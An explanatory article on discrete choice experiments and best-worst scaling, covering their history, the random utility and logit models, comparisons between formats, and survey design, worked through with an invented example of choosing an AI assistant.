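# Measuring relative importance with discrete choice experiments and best-worst scaling

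## How choices show what people weigh

Discrete choice experiments and best-worst scaling are survey methods for finding out how much different considerations matter to people. In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), respondents repeatedly choose between options, such as two medical treatments or two ways of getting to work, while the researcher varies the options' features according to a plan. In best-worst scaling (BWS), respondents look at three or more things and pick the best and the worst, or the most and the least important. The researcher infers the weights from these choices using a statistical model of how people choose, rather than asking respondents to state them. Health economists, transport planners, market researchers and political scientists all use these methods. Marketers call DCEs "choice-based conjoint analysis" and the most common form of BWS "MaxDiff".

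### The trouble with ratings

Asking people to rate each consideration from 1 to 10 is simpler than asking them to choose, but it lets them give everything a 9. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, explain that people tend to call everything important because rating involves no trade-off. The scores then cluster near the top of the scale, and the researcher can't tell the considerations apart. Some respondents also shift their ratings towards what they believe society values, and people in different countries may use the scale differently. The same gap between two ratings may also mean a large difference to one person and a slight one to another, and researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

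Choices avoid much of this problem. Suppose one treatment lengthens life and another leaves the patient better able to wash, dress and cook. Anyone who picks the first gives up what the second offers. A single choice shows only that this much extra life outweighed this much loss of ability. But if the researcher keeps changing the amounts, the person will eventually switch, and the switching points trace an indifference curve, the set of combinations that the person finds equally good. The slope of the curve is the rate at which the person would give up one thing for the other. A patient who values length of life highly will want a larger gain in daily functioning in exchange for a year of life than a patient who values it less. This rate precisely defines how much weight a person gives one thing relative to the other, and it does not depend on how that person uses a ten-point scale.

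With best-worst questions, people compare considerations more directly. In *Food Values*, Lusk and Briggeman (2009) used best-worst scaling to compare eleven values relevant to what people eat. Safety, nutrition, taste and price were among the most important on average, and fairness, tradition and origin were among the least, although people differed a good deal. The same respondents might well have given fairness a high rating, but here they had to decide whether it mattered more than the other values.

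### From paired comparisons to choice experiments

Both methods build on an idea from the psychologist Leon Thurstone, who published a theory in 1927 of how people compare two things. He supposed that the impression a thing makes on a person varies from one occasion to the next, so the same person will not always give the same answer. The answers will vary often when the person sees the two things as close and will nearly always be the same when the person sees them as far apart, so the frequency of each answer measures the distance between them.

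Thurstone soon tried to apply this sort of work to economics. According to Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train's *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (2019), he presented a paper to the Econometric Society in 1931 that proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be just as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. He collected answers about hats, shoes and overcoats and fitted indifference curves to them. Two economists in the audience, Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch, objected that the exact point of indifference is hard to determine when goods come in whole units, and doubted that answers given outside a market could predict behaviour in one. Wallis and Friedman were harsher in 1942, writing that the method's shortcomings "probably cannot be overcome in any experiment involving economic stimuli and human beings". Economists made no systematic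 attempt to use stated preferences to study demand for some forty years after Thurstone's paper.

Meanwhile, a second line of work developed in mathematical psychology, where Luce and Tukey founded the theory of conjoint measurement in 1964. The theory sets out the conditions under which a person's ranking of combinations of features can be represented as if the person gave each feature a number and added the numbers. Green and Rao brought the approach into marketing in 1971, and market researchers were soon asking people to rank or rate imaginary products. The early results were useful for grouping buyers and targeting advertisements but unreliable for predicting demand, according to Ben-Akiva and colleagues. Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010), in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis*, trace this weakness to the theory's lack of any account of error. People's rankings generally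 violate at least one of its axioms, and the theory gave researchers no way to judge how many violations were too many.

The economist Daniel McFadden supplied the missing account of error and applied it to choices people had actually made. According to Econlib's biography, the work began in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked for help with data on where the California highway department had decided to put freeways. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972), a working paper published in 1974, set out the model that most choice experiments still start from. In a lecture printed in Access Magazine, McFadden credits Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce with the ideas and says he added a practical way of using them with data. He tested the model by forecasting what share of travellers would ride BART, the rail system then under construction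 around San Francisco. The official forecast was 15% and his was 6.3%, and ridership after the opening was close to his figure.

In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined McFadden's statistics with the designed products of conjoint analysis. Their respondents chose products from a series of menus, much as they would in a shop, instead of ranking or rating them. In a study of paper towels, for instance, each towel on the menu would have a price, a number of sheets, a brand and some measure of absorbency and strength. The researcher could then analyse these choices just as McFadden had analysed real ones.

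In 1987, at the University of Alberta, Louviere devised best-worst scaling, which has people name the worst option as well as the best. Louviere, Flynn and Marley explain in *Best-Worst Scaling* that "worst" answers are useful because they give information about the less attractive options, which "best" answers barely provide. Finn and Louviere published the first application in 1992, on the kind of question about public concerns used in opinion polls. The method now has three forms, in which people pick among whole items, among the features of a single option, or among complete options.

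Researchers disagree about whether to call DCEs a kind of conjoint analysis. Louviere and colleagues consider this a mistake, because conjoint measurement is a theory about the behaviour of numbers, while the random utility model is a theory about human behaviour. The distinction seems right for the older ranking and rating studies, but a choice-based conjoint survey analysed with McFadden's model is a DCE under another name. Louviere and colleagues themselves remark that many who claim to do conjoint analysis are really running DCEs.

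### The parts of a choice experiment

As an invented example, suppose a researcher wants to know what people weigh when they choose an AI assistant. The assistants differ in how often they give wrong answers, how often they refuse legitimate requests, whether the provider keeps users' conversations, and what they cost. Each of these four features is an attribute, and the values it can take in the survey are its levels. The last column of the table gives invented coefficients like those the researcher might estimate from the survey responses.

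| Attribute | Levels | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2%, 6% or 10% of answers | −0.20 per percentage point |
| Wrongful refusals | 1, 5 or 15 per 100 legitimate requests | −0.05 per refusal |
| Conversations | provider does not keep them, or keeps them | −0.80 if it keeps them |
| Monthly price | $0, $10 or $20 | −0.04 per dollar |

A profile describes one complete assistant, with a level for every attribute. The levels in the table allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 different profiles. A choice task is a question in which the respondent sees two or more profiles and picks one. According to a review that Mühlbacher and colleagues cite, a typical health survey has 8 to 12 such tasks.

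Utility is the number that the researcher's model gives a profile, with higher numbers for profiles that people choose more often. A coefficient is the change in utility when an attribute changes by one unit or one level. Utility has no natural unit or zero. Adding 100 to every profile's utility would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between utilities. All the coefficients above are negative because all four attributes are drawbacks, so a utility of zero would belong to a free assistant that never erred, never wrongly refused and kept nothing.

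Now take one choice task. Assistant A makes errors in 2% of its answers and wrongly refuses 15 requests in 100; its provider does not keep conversations, and it costs $10. Assistant B makes errors in 6% of its answers and wrongly refuses only 1 request in 100; its provider does keep conversations, and it also costs $10. Writing V for the utility that the attributes account for:

V(A) = (−0.20 × 2) + (−0.05 × 15) + 0 + (−0.04 × 10) = −0.40 − 0.75 − 0.40 = −1.55

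V(B) = (−0.20 × 6) + (−0.05 × 1) − 0.80 + (−0.04 × 10) = −1.20 − 0.05 − 0.80 − 0.40 = −2.45

A is ahead by 0.90. It loses 0.70 to B on refusals, but gains 0.80 on errors and another 0.80 on privacy.

### The random utility model

If V were the whole story, everyone with these coefficients would choose A every time. People do not behave like that, and the random utility model makes room for it by splitting the utility of each option into two parts:

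U = V + ε

Here V is the part that the researcher can explain from the attributes, and ε (the error) is everything else. Economists have usually taken the error to stand for influences the researcher doesn't observe, such as a respondent's bad experience with a similar product. Psychologists add that people are inconsistent and may answer the same question differently on another day. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, so a predicted share of 71% can mean that 71 in 100 people with the same coefficients would choose A, or that one such person would choose it 71 times in 100.

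A person picks A when U(A) is greater than U(B), which is to say when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). To turn this into a probability one has to assume something about how the errors are distributed. Thurstone used the normal distribution, and Louviere and colleagues think that this held the theory back for decades, because with more than two options the normal distribution yields no formula that one can simply write down and compute. McFadden assumed instead that the errors are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks much like the normal but is slightly lopsided. The probability of choosing A then takes a simple form, the multinomial logit:

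P(A) = exp(s·V(A)) / Σ exp(s·V(j))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options j in the choice task, including A. With s = 1, exp(−1.55) is about 0.212 and exp(−2.45) is about 0.086, so the chance of choosing A is 0.212 / (0.212 + 0.086), or about 71%. If B were free, its utility would rise to −2.05 and the chance of choosing A would drop to about 62%, so A would still be the more likely choice.

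The multiplier s is the scale parameter, which reflects how consistent the choices are. It is inversely proportional to the spread of the errors, and for Gumbel errors the standard deviation is about 1.28 divided by s. If s were 2, A's lead of 0.90 would give it about 86% of the choices; if s were 0.5, about 61%; and as s falls towards zero, the two options approach an even split, whatever their attributes. Because s enters the formula only as a multiplier of V, people with the coefficients in the table and s = 1 would choose exactly as people with coefficients half as large and s = 2. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using one data set, so they normally fix s at 1. The estimated coefficients then include the effect of s, which calls for caution when comparing them between groups.

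### What the model takes for granted

Researchers who use the model assume that respondents make trade-offs, so that enough of one thing makes up for a loss of another. Some respondents show no sign of doing so. In every task, a person may choose the assistant whose provider does not keep conversations, whatever else is on offer. In the example, the other three attributes can add at most 3.10 units of utility (1.60 from errors, 0.70 from refusals and 0.80 from price). Leaving noise aside, anyone for whom keeping conversations lowers utility by more than that will always choose privacy, and their answers will be the same whether the loss is 4 units or 40. Such a person may refuse on principle to give up privacy, whatever the offer. But Mühlbacher and colleagues point out that the survey may be at fault, if it never offered an alternative attractive enough to change the person's choice.

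The formula for V also assumes that utilities add up, so a wrongful refusal lowers V by 0.05 regardless of the rest of the profile. This may well be false. Someone may hardly mind when an assistant that is wrong one time in ten declines to answer, because they don't trust it anyway, but mind a lot when a reliable one does. It is also doubtful that each extra percentage point of error does the same harm at 9% as at 2%, and Mühlbacher and colleagues regard constant coefficients as a local approximation at best. The researcher can add a term for the product of two attributes, such as errors times refusals, and estimate its size from the data, but only if the survey contains the right combinations of levels. Louviere and colleagues complain that almost all published conjoint studies used small designs, most of which made additivity impossible to test, and they warn that wrongly assuming additivity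 can greatly change estimates of what people would pay.

The remaining assumption is specific to the logit. The odds of choosing A over B depend only on A and B, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the numbers above, the odds are about 2.46 to 1. Suppose a third company launches assistant C, an exact copy of B. One would expect C to take its customers mainly from B, leaving A with about 71%, as before. In the logit, A's odds against each of the twins must stay at 2.46 to 1, so A falls to 55% and B and C get about 22% each. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it, in which the errors of similar options can move together and people can differ in their tastes. The problem arises when someone uses coefficients from a survey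 with two profiles per task to predict shares in a market with several near-copies. The survey itself doesn't reveal it, because its tasks have no third option to affect the odds.

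## Choosing between choice experiments and best-worst scaling

Someone studying what matters to people in an AI assistant can run a DCE or any of the three forms of BWS. Researchers usually analyse all four with the same random utility model, but respondents compare different things in each format. When researchers have tried two of the formats on the same people, the weights have sometimes differed.

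### One question in each format

The table shows assistants A and B from the earlier choice task and adds a third, C.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Wrongful refusals per 100 requests | 15 | 1 | 5 |
| Conversations | not kept | kept | not kept |
| Monthly price | $10 | $10 | $0 |

In a DCE, the respondent might see A and B and be asked "Which would you choose?" From many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much of one attribute people would give up for another. With the invented coefficients used earlier (−0.20 per percentage point of errors, −0.05 per refusal and −0.04 per dollar), one percentage point fewer errors is worth four fewer refusals per 100, or $5 a month.

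The object case doesn't use the table. Respondents answer a question such as "Which of these matters most to you in an AI assistant, and which matters least: accuracy, few wrongful refusals, privacy or a low price?" Their answers rank the items, but the items have no levels. Someone with the coefficients above might well answer "accuracy", because going from 10% errors to 2% adds 1.60 to utility, more than any other attribute in the survey can add. The same person would still choose an assistant with 3% errors over one with 2% to save $20 a month, since the extra errors lower utility by 0.20 and paying the $20 lowers it by 0.80. So a developer who learns only that accuracy matters most still doesn't know how much accuracy people want, or whether the last percentage point is worth paying for.

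The object case has the advantage of handling long lists of items. In the 35 African studies that Beres, Campoamor and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Using best-worst scaling to inform policy decisions in Africa*, the average survey covered about 16 items, showed about 5 at a time and gave each respondent about 14 tasks. A DCE with 16 attributes and two alternatives per task would show people 32 pieces of information in every task.

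In the profile case, the respondent sees assistant A alone and says which of its four features is best and which is worst. They might pick the 2% error rate as best and the 15 refusals as worst. These answers compare levels of different attributes directly, which a DCE does not do. The assistant survey has eleven levels. Estimating a separate number for each level in a DCE gives seven numbers, because one level of each of the four attributes has to serve as the reference for that attribute's other levels. The profile case can use a single reference level for all the attributes, so it gives ten numbers on one scale. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) argue for this format in *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling*. Health researchers sometimes want to check a claim such as "waiting time is more important to patients than continuity of care". Ordinary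 DCE estimates don't directly support such claims, because they only describe departures from a reference profile.

The drawback is that respondents never choose between whole assistants, so they never have to give up one thing to get another. If a respondent calls the 15 refusals the worst thing about A, we still don't know whether they would accept more errors to get rid of them, or whether they would use A at all. Krucien, Watson and Ryan make this objection in *Is best-worst scaling suitable for health state valuation?* They point out that Coast and colleagues, who used the profile case to value older people's quality of life, called their own results values, not preferences, for this reason.

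In the multi-profile case, respondents see all three assistants and pick the best and the worst. Someone who picks A as best and B as worst has ranked them A, C, B. This is a DCE with an extra question, and it yields the same kind of exchange rates. It is also the least common form in health research. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* (Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues, 2016) counted 53 BWS studies, of which 24 used the object case, 24 the profile case and five the multi-profile case.

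### What the extra answer adds

Suppose a respondent to the object-case question names accuracy as the most important of four items and price as the least. The four items form six pairs. Accuracy ranks above the other three items and price ranks below the other three, but both sets of comparisons include accuracy against price, so the two answers settle five pairs. Only the order of refusals and privacy remains unknown. In general, k items form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and naming the best and the worst settles 2(k − 1) − 1 = 2k − 3 of them.

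| Items shown | Pairs | Settled by "best" alone | Settled by "best" and "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 17 |

The share of settled pairs falls quickly as the list grows, which is a good reason to show four or five items at a time. However, the count slightly overstates how much the method reveals, because it assumes that both answers are free of error. One careless answer can get several pairs wrong at once, so five pairs settled by two answers contain less information than five separate questions would. The count also assumes that the person has a single order in mind and chooses the last item in it as "worst".

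A full ranking shows the order of every pair of items. With three or four items this takes little extra work, but a list of 16 has 120 pairs, and people generally find it easier to pick out the extremes of a list than to sort its middle. Dividing 100 points among the items also forces a trade-off, and the points seem to show how far apart the items are as well as their order. But a person who gives accuracy 40 points and privacy 20 may not mean that accuracy is twice as important, and with 16 items the average is about six points each, which leaves little room for fine distinctions. If the items have no levels, points and rankings also have the same weakness as the object case.

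As for ratings, Chrzan and Golovashkina compared six ways of measuring importance in 2006. According to Mühlbacher and colleagues, they concluded that BWS separated the attributes better and improved the prediction of actual decisions. Ratings do have one advantage over all the forced choices. A respondent who considers every item trivial can rate them all 1, but in a best-worst task may give exactly the same answers as someone who considers them all vital. Researchers can fix this by adding a question with a fixed comparison, such as whether the treatment shown is better than the respondent's current one.

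### Do the formats produce the same weights?

The fullest comparison is the review by Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves (2017), *A systematic review comparing the acceptability, validity and concordance of Discrete Choice Experiments...*. They searched seven databases up to the end of 2016 and found twelve studies. Nine compared a DCE with the profile case, one a DCE with the multi-profile case, and two the profile case with the multi-profile case. None used the object case, so the studies provide no evidence on whether a ranking of bare items would match the weights from a DCE.

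Most studies that compared a DCE with the profile case found that the weights pointed in the same direction and came in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher where researchers reported them. The correlations are high partly because some comparisons are obvious. Any two sensible methods will rank a 2% error rate above a 10% one. Several studies found weaker agreement among attributes in the middle of the ranking, or differences in the size of the weights. The formats disagreed badly in two studies, including a survey by Whitty and colleagues about which health technologies the government should fund, where the correlation was only 0.29. Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves conclude that the two formats may be measuring different things.

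The differences in size matter most to anyone who wants exchange rates between attributes. Researchers at the University of Twente surveyed 429 American men aged 45 to 65 about hip replacement, using 12 profile-case questions and 8 DCE questions. The attributes included pain relief, ability to do sports and daily activities, and the risk of further surgery. The two formats gave similar attribute weights but different values for the highest risk of further surgery the men would accept, according to *Study Finds Best-Worst Scaling Comparable to Discrete Choice Experiment in Estimating Patient Preferences* (2016), from ISPOR, the health economics society whose journal published the work. The researchers advised decision makers not to rely on this threshold alone.

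A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the DCE gives errors a weight of 0.20 per percentage point and refusals a weight of 0.05 each, while the profile case gives 0.16 and 0.08. Both methods put errors first, but one percentage point of errors is worth four refusals in the DCE and only two in the profile case. Because an exchange rate is the ratio of two weights, modest differences in opposite directions compound.

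The other study with poor agreement is by Krucien and colleagues, who surveyed 293 people with glaucoma, an eye disease. The health states in the survey varied in six respects, including vision, mobility and eye discomfort, from no difficulty to severe difficulty. Each page of the questionnaire had a DCE task, which asked which of two states was worse, followed by a profile-case task about one of them. The correlation between the two sets of weights ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 depending on the statistical model, and was lowest in the model that fitted best. The levels' weights also tended to be closer together in the profile case. In the DCE, severe difficulty with mobility had about three times the weight of some difficulty, compared with about one and a half times in the profile case. A treatment that relieved severe difficulties would therefore look less valuable with the profile-case weights.

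Krucien and colleagues conclude that the DCE is probably the better method, partly because the profile-case answers did worse on tests of rationality. In the DCE, 73% of the patients passed all five checks on whether they could recognise a plainly worse state, while nobody passed all six checks in the profile case. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the researchers had to invent the profile-case checks, which assume that some difficulty in one area of life is always better than quite a lot of difficulty in any other. Whitty and Oliveira Gonçalves consider this a strong assumption, since the survey's premise is that some areas matter more than others.

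The wording may also have caused problems. Patients had to name the "best" aspect of states that often consisted mainly of difficulties, and the researchers concede that some may have taken "best" and "worst" to mean most and least worrying. When patients repeated a task, only 3% of their "best" answers matched, fewer than the one in six expected from random picking, which vague preferences alone can't easily explain. The study is therefore better evidence that profile case tasks fail when carelessly worded than that they always fail.

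DCEs and best-worst scaling seem to give more similar results when both ask people to compare whole options. In the only study in the review that compared a DCE with the multi-profile case, Xie and colleagues found similar weights for health states, with narrower margins of error in the multi-profile case. Yoo and Doiron compared the profile and multi-profile cases for nursing jobs and found that pay mattered more relative to other features when people compared complete jobs. Prices may carry less weight when people don't have to give up anything to get a better one. If so, the profile case would be a poor way to measure what people would pay.

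### Which format is easier to answer?

The evidence does not support the claim, often made by advocates of BWS, that it is easier than a DCE. Advocates argue that people quickly notice extremes and, in the profile case, have only one option to read. But of the four studies in the review that compared the difficulty of the DCE and the profile case, two found little difference, two found the profile case harder in at least one respect, and none found the DCE harder.

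In *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice...*, Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014) looked into the reasons by having 24 staff and students at an Australian university think aloud while answering seven DCE tasks and seven profile-case tasks about which health technologies deserved funding. In the DCE, participants clearly traded features against each other. However, one participant counted the features on which each option did well and chose the option with the higher count, which is not how the usual model assumes people decide. Participants traded less in the profile case, and some named the same feature as least important every time.

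Some participants were reluctant to call something "least important" when they considered it important, and others thought that applying the label to something irrelevant would wrongly imply that it mattered. Participants rated the profile case as harder than the DCE, with average scores of 3.5 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, and 18 of the 24 preferred the DCE, mostly because they could see complete options side by side. Of the six who preferred the profile case, some disliked having to accept a feature they objected to as part of a package in the DCE, and one felt less ethical conflict when not choosing between two groups of patients.

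A sample of 24 people from one campus can't establish how common these reactions are, but 73% of respondents in the larger survey on the same topic also preferred the DCE. Preferences may depend on the topic. In interviews by Janssen and colleagues, some people liked the DCE because it resembled everyday decisions, others liked the profile case because there was less to read, and neither was a clear favourite.

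The multi-profile case takes more effort to complete than a DCE. In Xie and colleagues' study, 22% of people reported severe difficulty choosing among three health states in the multi-profile case, compared with 16% choosing between two in the DCE. The multi-profile survey also took longer, at 10.3 minutes compared with 7.8.

### Is "worst" the reverse of "best"?

Researchers who combine best and worst answers usually assume that whatever makes people more likely to pick an option as best makes them less likely, to the same degree, to pick it as worst. This can fail in several ways. Suppose half of a sample want an assistant to keep their conversations and the other half strongly object. The feature will get many "best" answers and many "worst" answers, and if the researcher subtracts one count from the other, it will look as if nobody cares about it. People may also use a simpler rule for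 "worst", such as always rejecting the option with a certain feature.

Both explanations came up in *What are colorectal cancer survivors' preferences for dietary advice?* In this multi-profile study, estimates of how much people would pay differed significantly depending on whether the researchers used the best or the worst choices. Almost everyone except younger men picked profiles with advice by email as worst, possibly without looking at the rest of the profile. Telephone calls and group discussions, however, may have appealed to some people and put off others.

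Studies that tested whether best and worst choices reflect the same preferences have reached different conclusions. Hawkins and colleagues found in 2014 that best and worst choices were mirror images and concluded that both drew on the same information. Krucien and colleagues found in 2019 that the two kinds of choice reflected different preferences, even after allowing for one being noisier than the other.

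A large experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond the word "worst". Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022), in *Two for the price of one*, asked 2,935 Australian taxpayers about policies to reduce obesity. Each of 16 tasks offered two policies and the current situation, which differed in the type of policy, the resulting obesity rate and the extra tax. The researchers randomly assigned people to pick their favourite and then the worst of the remaining two, to pick their favourite and then the better of the remaining two, or to rank all three options at once. Each method produces a complete order of the three options, so all should lead to the same exchange rates. The table shows how much extra tax people would pay per year for each percentage point off the obesity rate.

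| Method | From first choices | From second choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best, then worst | $5.77 | $7.71 |
| Best, then second best | $5.72 | $6.69 |
| Full ranking | $5.44 | $6.40 |

First choices yield nearly the same amounts under all three methods. Second choices yield higher amounts in every row, and the gap is about twice as large in the row where respondents had to name a worst option as in the other two. The amounts have standard errors between $0.47 and $0.87, so the dollar gaps alone are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a test on all the attributes together, which firmly rejected the hypothesis that first and second choices reflected the same preferences, even after allowing for differences in consistency. "Worst" choices were also the least consistent.

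Ranking was the most popular of the three methods, and 69% of those who used it called it easy, compared with 59% for picking the worst option and 49% for picking the second best. Huls and colleagues doubt whether researchers should want more than one answer per task, but for those who do, they recommend ranking or repeated "best" questions over best-worst questions. It seems sensible to estimate the weights from first choices alone, and to add the other answers only if the two sets of weights agree. Otherwise the extra answers make the estimates more precise but move them away from what people would choose.

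### Matching the format to the question

| What the researcher wants to know | Format to use |
|---|---|
| Which of ten or more considerations matter most and least | Object case |
| How much of one thing people would give up for another, or what they would pay | DCE |
| The same, when there are too few respondents for an ordinary DCE | Full ranking of three profiles, or the multi-profile case, with a separate check on the first choices |
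| How levels of different attributes compare, such as a 2% error rate and private conversations | Profile case |
| Whether people care about any of the considerations | Ratings, or an added question with a fixed comparison |

A project may need two formats in turn. A researcher with 16 considerations that might matter in an AI assistant could use the object case to find the five or six that matter most, give each of them concrete levels, and run a DCE on those. The object-case scores can't replace the DCE, because even if privacy scores twice as high as price, that doesn't show how many dollars a month people would pay to stop a provider from keeping their conversations.

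## Building the survey: attributes, levels, choice tasks and sample size

A DCE yields weights only for the features the researcher included, and only over the range of values the researcher chose. Most of the decisions that limit the results therefore come before anyone answers a question. *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health* (Helter and Boehler, 2016) warns that a survey with the wrong attributes may mislead the people who act on its results.

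### Finding the attributes

Researchers usually collect a long list of candidate attributes and then cut it. *Designing Artificial Intelligence-Powered Health Care Assistants to Reach Vulnerable Populations*, a study of South African university students, began with a literature search. An eight-person advisory committee, with members who knew about HIV prevention and AI, then reviewed the results and extended them to 13 attributes. The researchers also ran a survey to rank the attributes.

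A literature search mostly turns up what earlier researchers thought of, so it helps to interview the people whose preferences the survey will measure. *Patterns in attribute selection and development reporting in patient preference studies* covers 28 DCEs, and in 27 of them the researchers had interviewed patients or held focus groups. That figure overstates how common the practice is, because the review left out papers that did not describe how the researchers chose their attributes. Only 14 of the 27 papers explained how the patients' comments had affected the choice. In the interim results of a much larger review, *Over 30 Years of Discrete Choice Experiment Studies in Health Economics*, Loria-Rebolledo, Watson and colleagues found that a smaller share of studies used interviews or similar methods to choose attributes from 2018 to 2024 than in earlier periods.

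Researchers usually cut the list with ranking exercises, but they may need to keep a low-ranked attribute, for example when a developer needs the weight of a minor feature that is expensive to provide. But every attribute takes up respondents' attention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 28 DCEs and found that usability features, such as the format in which an AI system presents its results, made up 37% of all attributes, more than any other group. Presentation format often ranked last in importance, while effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 applications studied.

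Most researchers use about five or six attributes. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, describes a free survey tool that allows at most six, on the grounds that respondents tire sharply beyond that. The tool can also use a language model to propose attributes and levels, but Brauner warns against adopting the proposals without grounding them in theory and subject knowledge.

### How attributes go wrong

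Suppose the assistant survey had separate attributes for "accuracy" and "reliability". Many people would take these to mean much the same thing and would struggle to picture an assistant that is accurate but unreliable. Their concern for correct answers would be split between two coefficients, making each look smaller than it should. In *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments*, Merlo, van Driel and Hall (2020) checked 34 DCEs with doctors and other primary care staff for this problem and judged 82% of them free of overlap between attributes.

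A related problem arises when one attribute causes another. Users spend time checking answers because some contain errors, so a researcher might add an attribute for monthly hours of checking. Some profiles would then combine a 10% error rate with almost no checking, which respondents may not believe. If they do believe it, the coefficient for errors measures only the harm errors do when checking time is held constant. A developer who used that coefficient to value a more accurate model would leave out the time it saves. It is usually better to include only the cause or only the consequence, whichever the developer can control.

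Respondents may interpret a vague word in different ways. One may think a "fair" assistant gives everyone the same answer, another that it works equally well in every language, and a third that it doesn't take sides in politics. The coefficient for "fair" would then average the weights of three different attributes, and the developer would not know which of them to provide. Describing something people could observe, such as the error rate for questions in Swahili, avoids this problem. Levels can also be vague. *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment* (Trapero-Bertran, Rodríguez-Martín and López-Bastida, 2019) lists levels for future health surveys that include "few", "moderate" and "many" side effects, without fixing the number each word stands for.

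Leaving out an important attribute biases the estimates most when respondents infer it from the attributes they can see. The assistant survey includes price but not capability. If respondents assume that a $20 assistant is more capable than a free one, and value the difference at 0.50 units of utility, the $20 price will appear to lower utility by only 0.30 instead of 0.80. The estimated price coefficient becomes −0.015 per dollar instead of −0.04. The apparent value of keeping conversations private then rises from $20 to $53 a month, although respondents care no more about privacy than before. Researchers can tell respondents that the assistants are otherwise identical, but not everyone will believe it.

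### Setting the levels

Levels have to be believable and far enough apart that people will sometimes trade one attribute for another. If the error rates in the survey were 2%, 2.5% and 3%, the whole range would be worth only 0.20 units. Few people would accept 15 wrongful refusals instead of one to get the lowest error rate, and a careless reader might conclude that they don't care about accuracy. If the highest error rate were 60%, almost everyone would reject an assistant with that rate whatever its other features, and researchers would learn nothing from those tasks about refusals or price. A wider range also gives an attribute a larger importance share, even if people's tastes stay the same.

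The best levels come from measurements, such as the error rates of assistants already on sale or the results of clinical trials, but sometimes there are none. The South African study treated cost as a set of categories rather than a continuous amount because it had no reliable figures for what similar tools cost users.

Two levels are enough to estimate a slope, but a third is needed to check whether the slope is constant. With error rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, the researcher can see whether the first four percentage points matter as much as the next four. Each extra level adds a number to estimate and so requires more answers. The studies that Trapero-Bertran and colleagues reviewed had an average of 3.3 levels per attribute.

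### Whether to offer "neither"

Customers can usually reject every option, but a survey that forces them to choose A or B doesn't show how many would. If the researcher adds "neither" to the task, the model estimates a utility for it along with the coefficients. With a utility of −2.00 for "neither", the predicted shares in the earlier choice between assistants A and B would be 49% for A, 20% for B and 31% for neither, instead of 71% for A and 29% for B.

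The drawback of a "neither" option is that people who pick it don't reveal which assistant they prefer, and some may pick it to avoid a hard decision. Researchers can instead ask which assistant is better and then whether the respondent would use it. A forced choice makes sense when people can't opt out, for example when an employer will install one of two assistants. In other cases, the extra option might be what the person has now. Merlo and colleagues mention a survey in which doctors could stay at their current practice instead of moving to either of the two on offer.

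Most discrete choice experiments in health force respondents to pick one of the hypothetical alternatives. Soekhai, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics*, found neither an opt-out nor a current-situation option in 64% of 301 studies. Sabin, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system*, found neither in 28 of 30. A forced choice may have been right in many of these surveys, but Merlo and colleagues found that 71% of the studies they reviewed gave no justification for using one.

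### Choosing which tasks to show

The 54 profiles in the assistant survey make 54 × 53 / 2 = 1,431 possible pairs, more than any respondent will answer. In 594 of these pairs, one assistant is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. Choosing it involves no trade-off, so there is little point in asking about those pairs.

For a long time, most researchers used orthogonal designs, in which every level of one attribute appears equally often with every level of each other attribute. The table shows such a design for errors, refusals and price, with nine assistants instead of 27.

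| | 1 refusal | 5 refusals | 15 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| 6% errors | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| 10% errors | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Each price appears once in every row and once in every column, so an assistant's price doesn't predict its error rate or its refusals. Using each of the nine combinations twice, once with conversations kept and once with them not kept, gives 18 profiles. To make choice tasks, the researcher can pair each profile with another in which every attribute moves to its next level, with the last level going back to the first. The researcher then divides the 18 tasks into two blocks of nine and randomly assigns each respondent one block. *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, a hospital survey by researchers in Sichuan with 216 possible profiles, used an orthogonal design of 36 tasks in four blocks of nine.

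The table also shows the main weakness of small orthogonal designs. Price isn't related to errors or refusals separately, but the two together determine it. If people particularly dislike an assistant that rarely errs but often refuses, that dislike will show up in the estimated effect of the $20 price in the top right corner, and the researcher can't separate the two effects. The tasks can also be wasteful, because the method ignores what people want. In three of the 18 tasks above, one assistant is worse than the other in every respect. Removing those tasks, or any profile that makes no sense, upsets the design's balance.

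With a randomised design, a computer draws the levels afresh for every task and respondent. This is the usual method in political science. Over a large sample every combination turns up, so the researcher can look for interactions that nobody anticipated. But about 42% of the pairs will have an obvious answer, like the 594 above, unless the researcher rules them out. In a small sample, two attributes may also be correlated by chance, which makes their effects hard to separate. Randomised surveys therefore need more respondents for the same precision.

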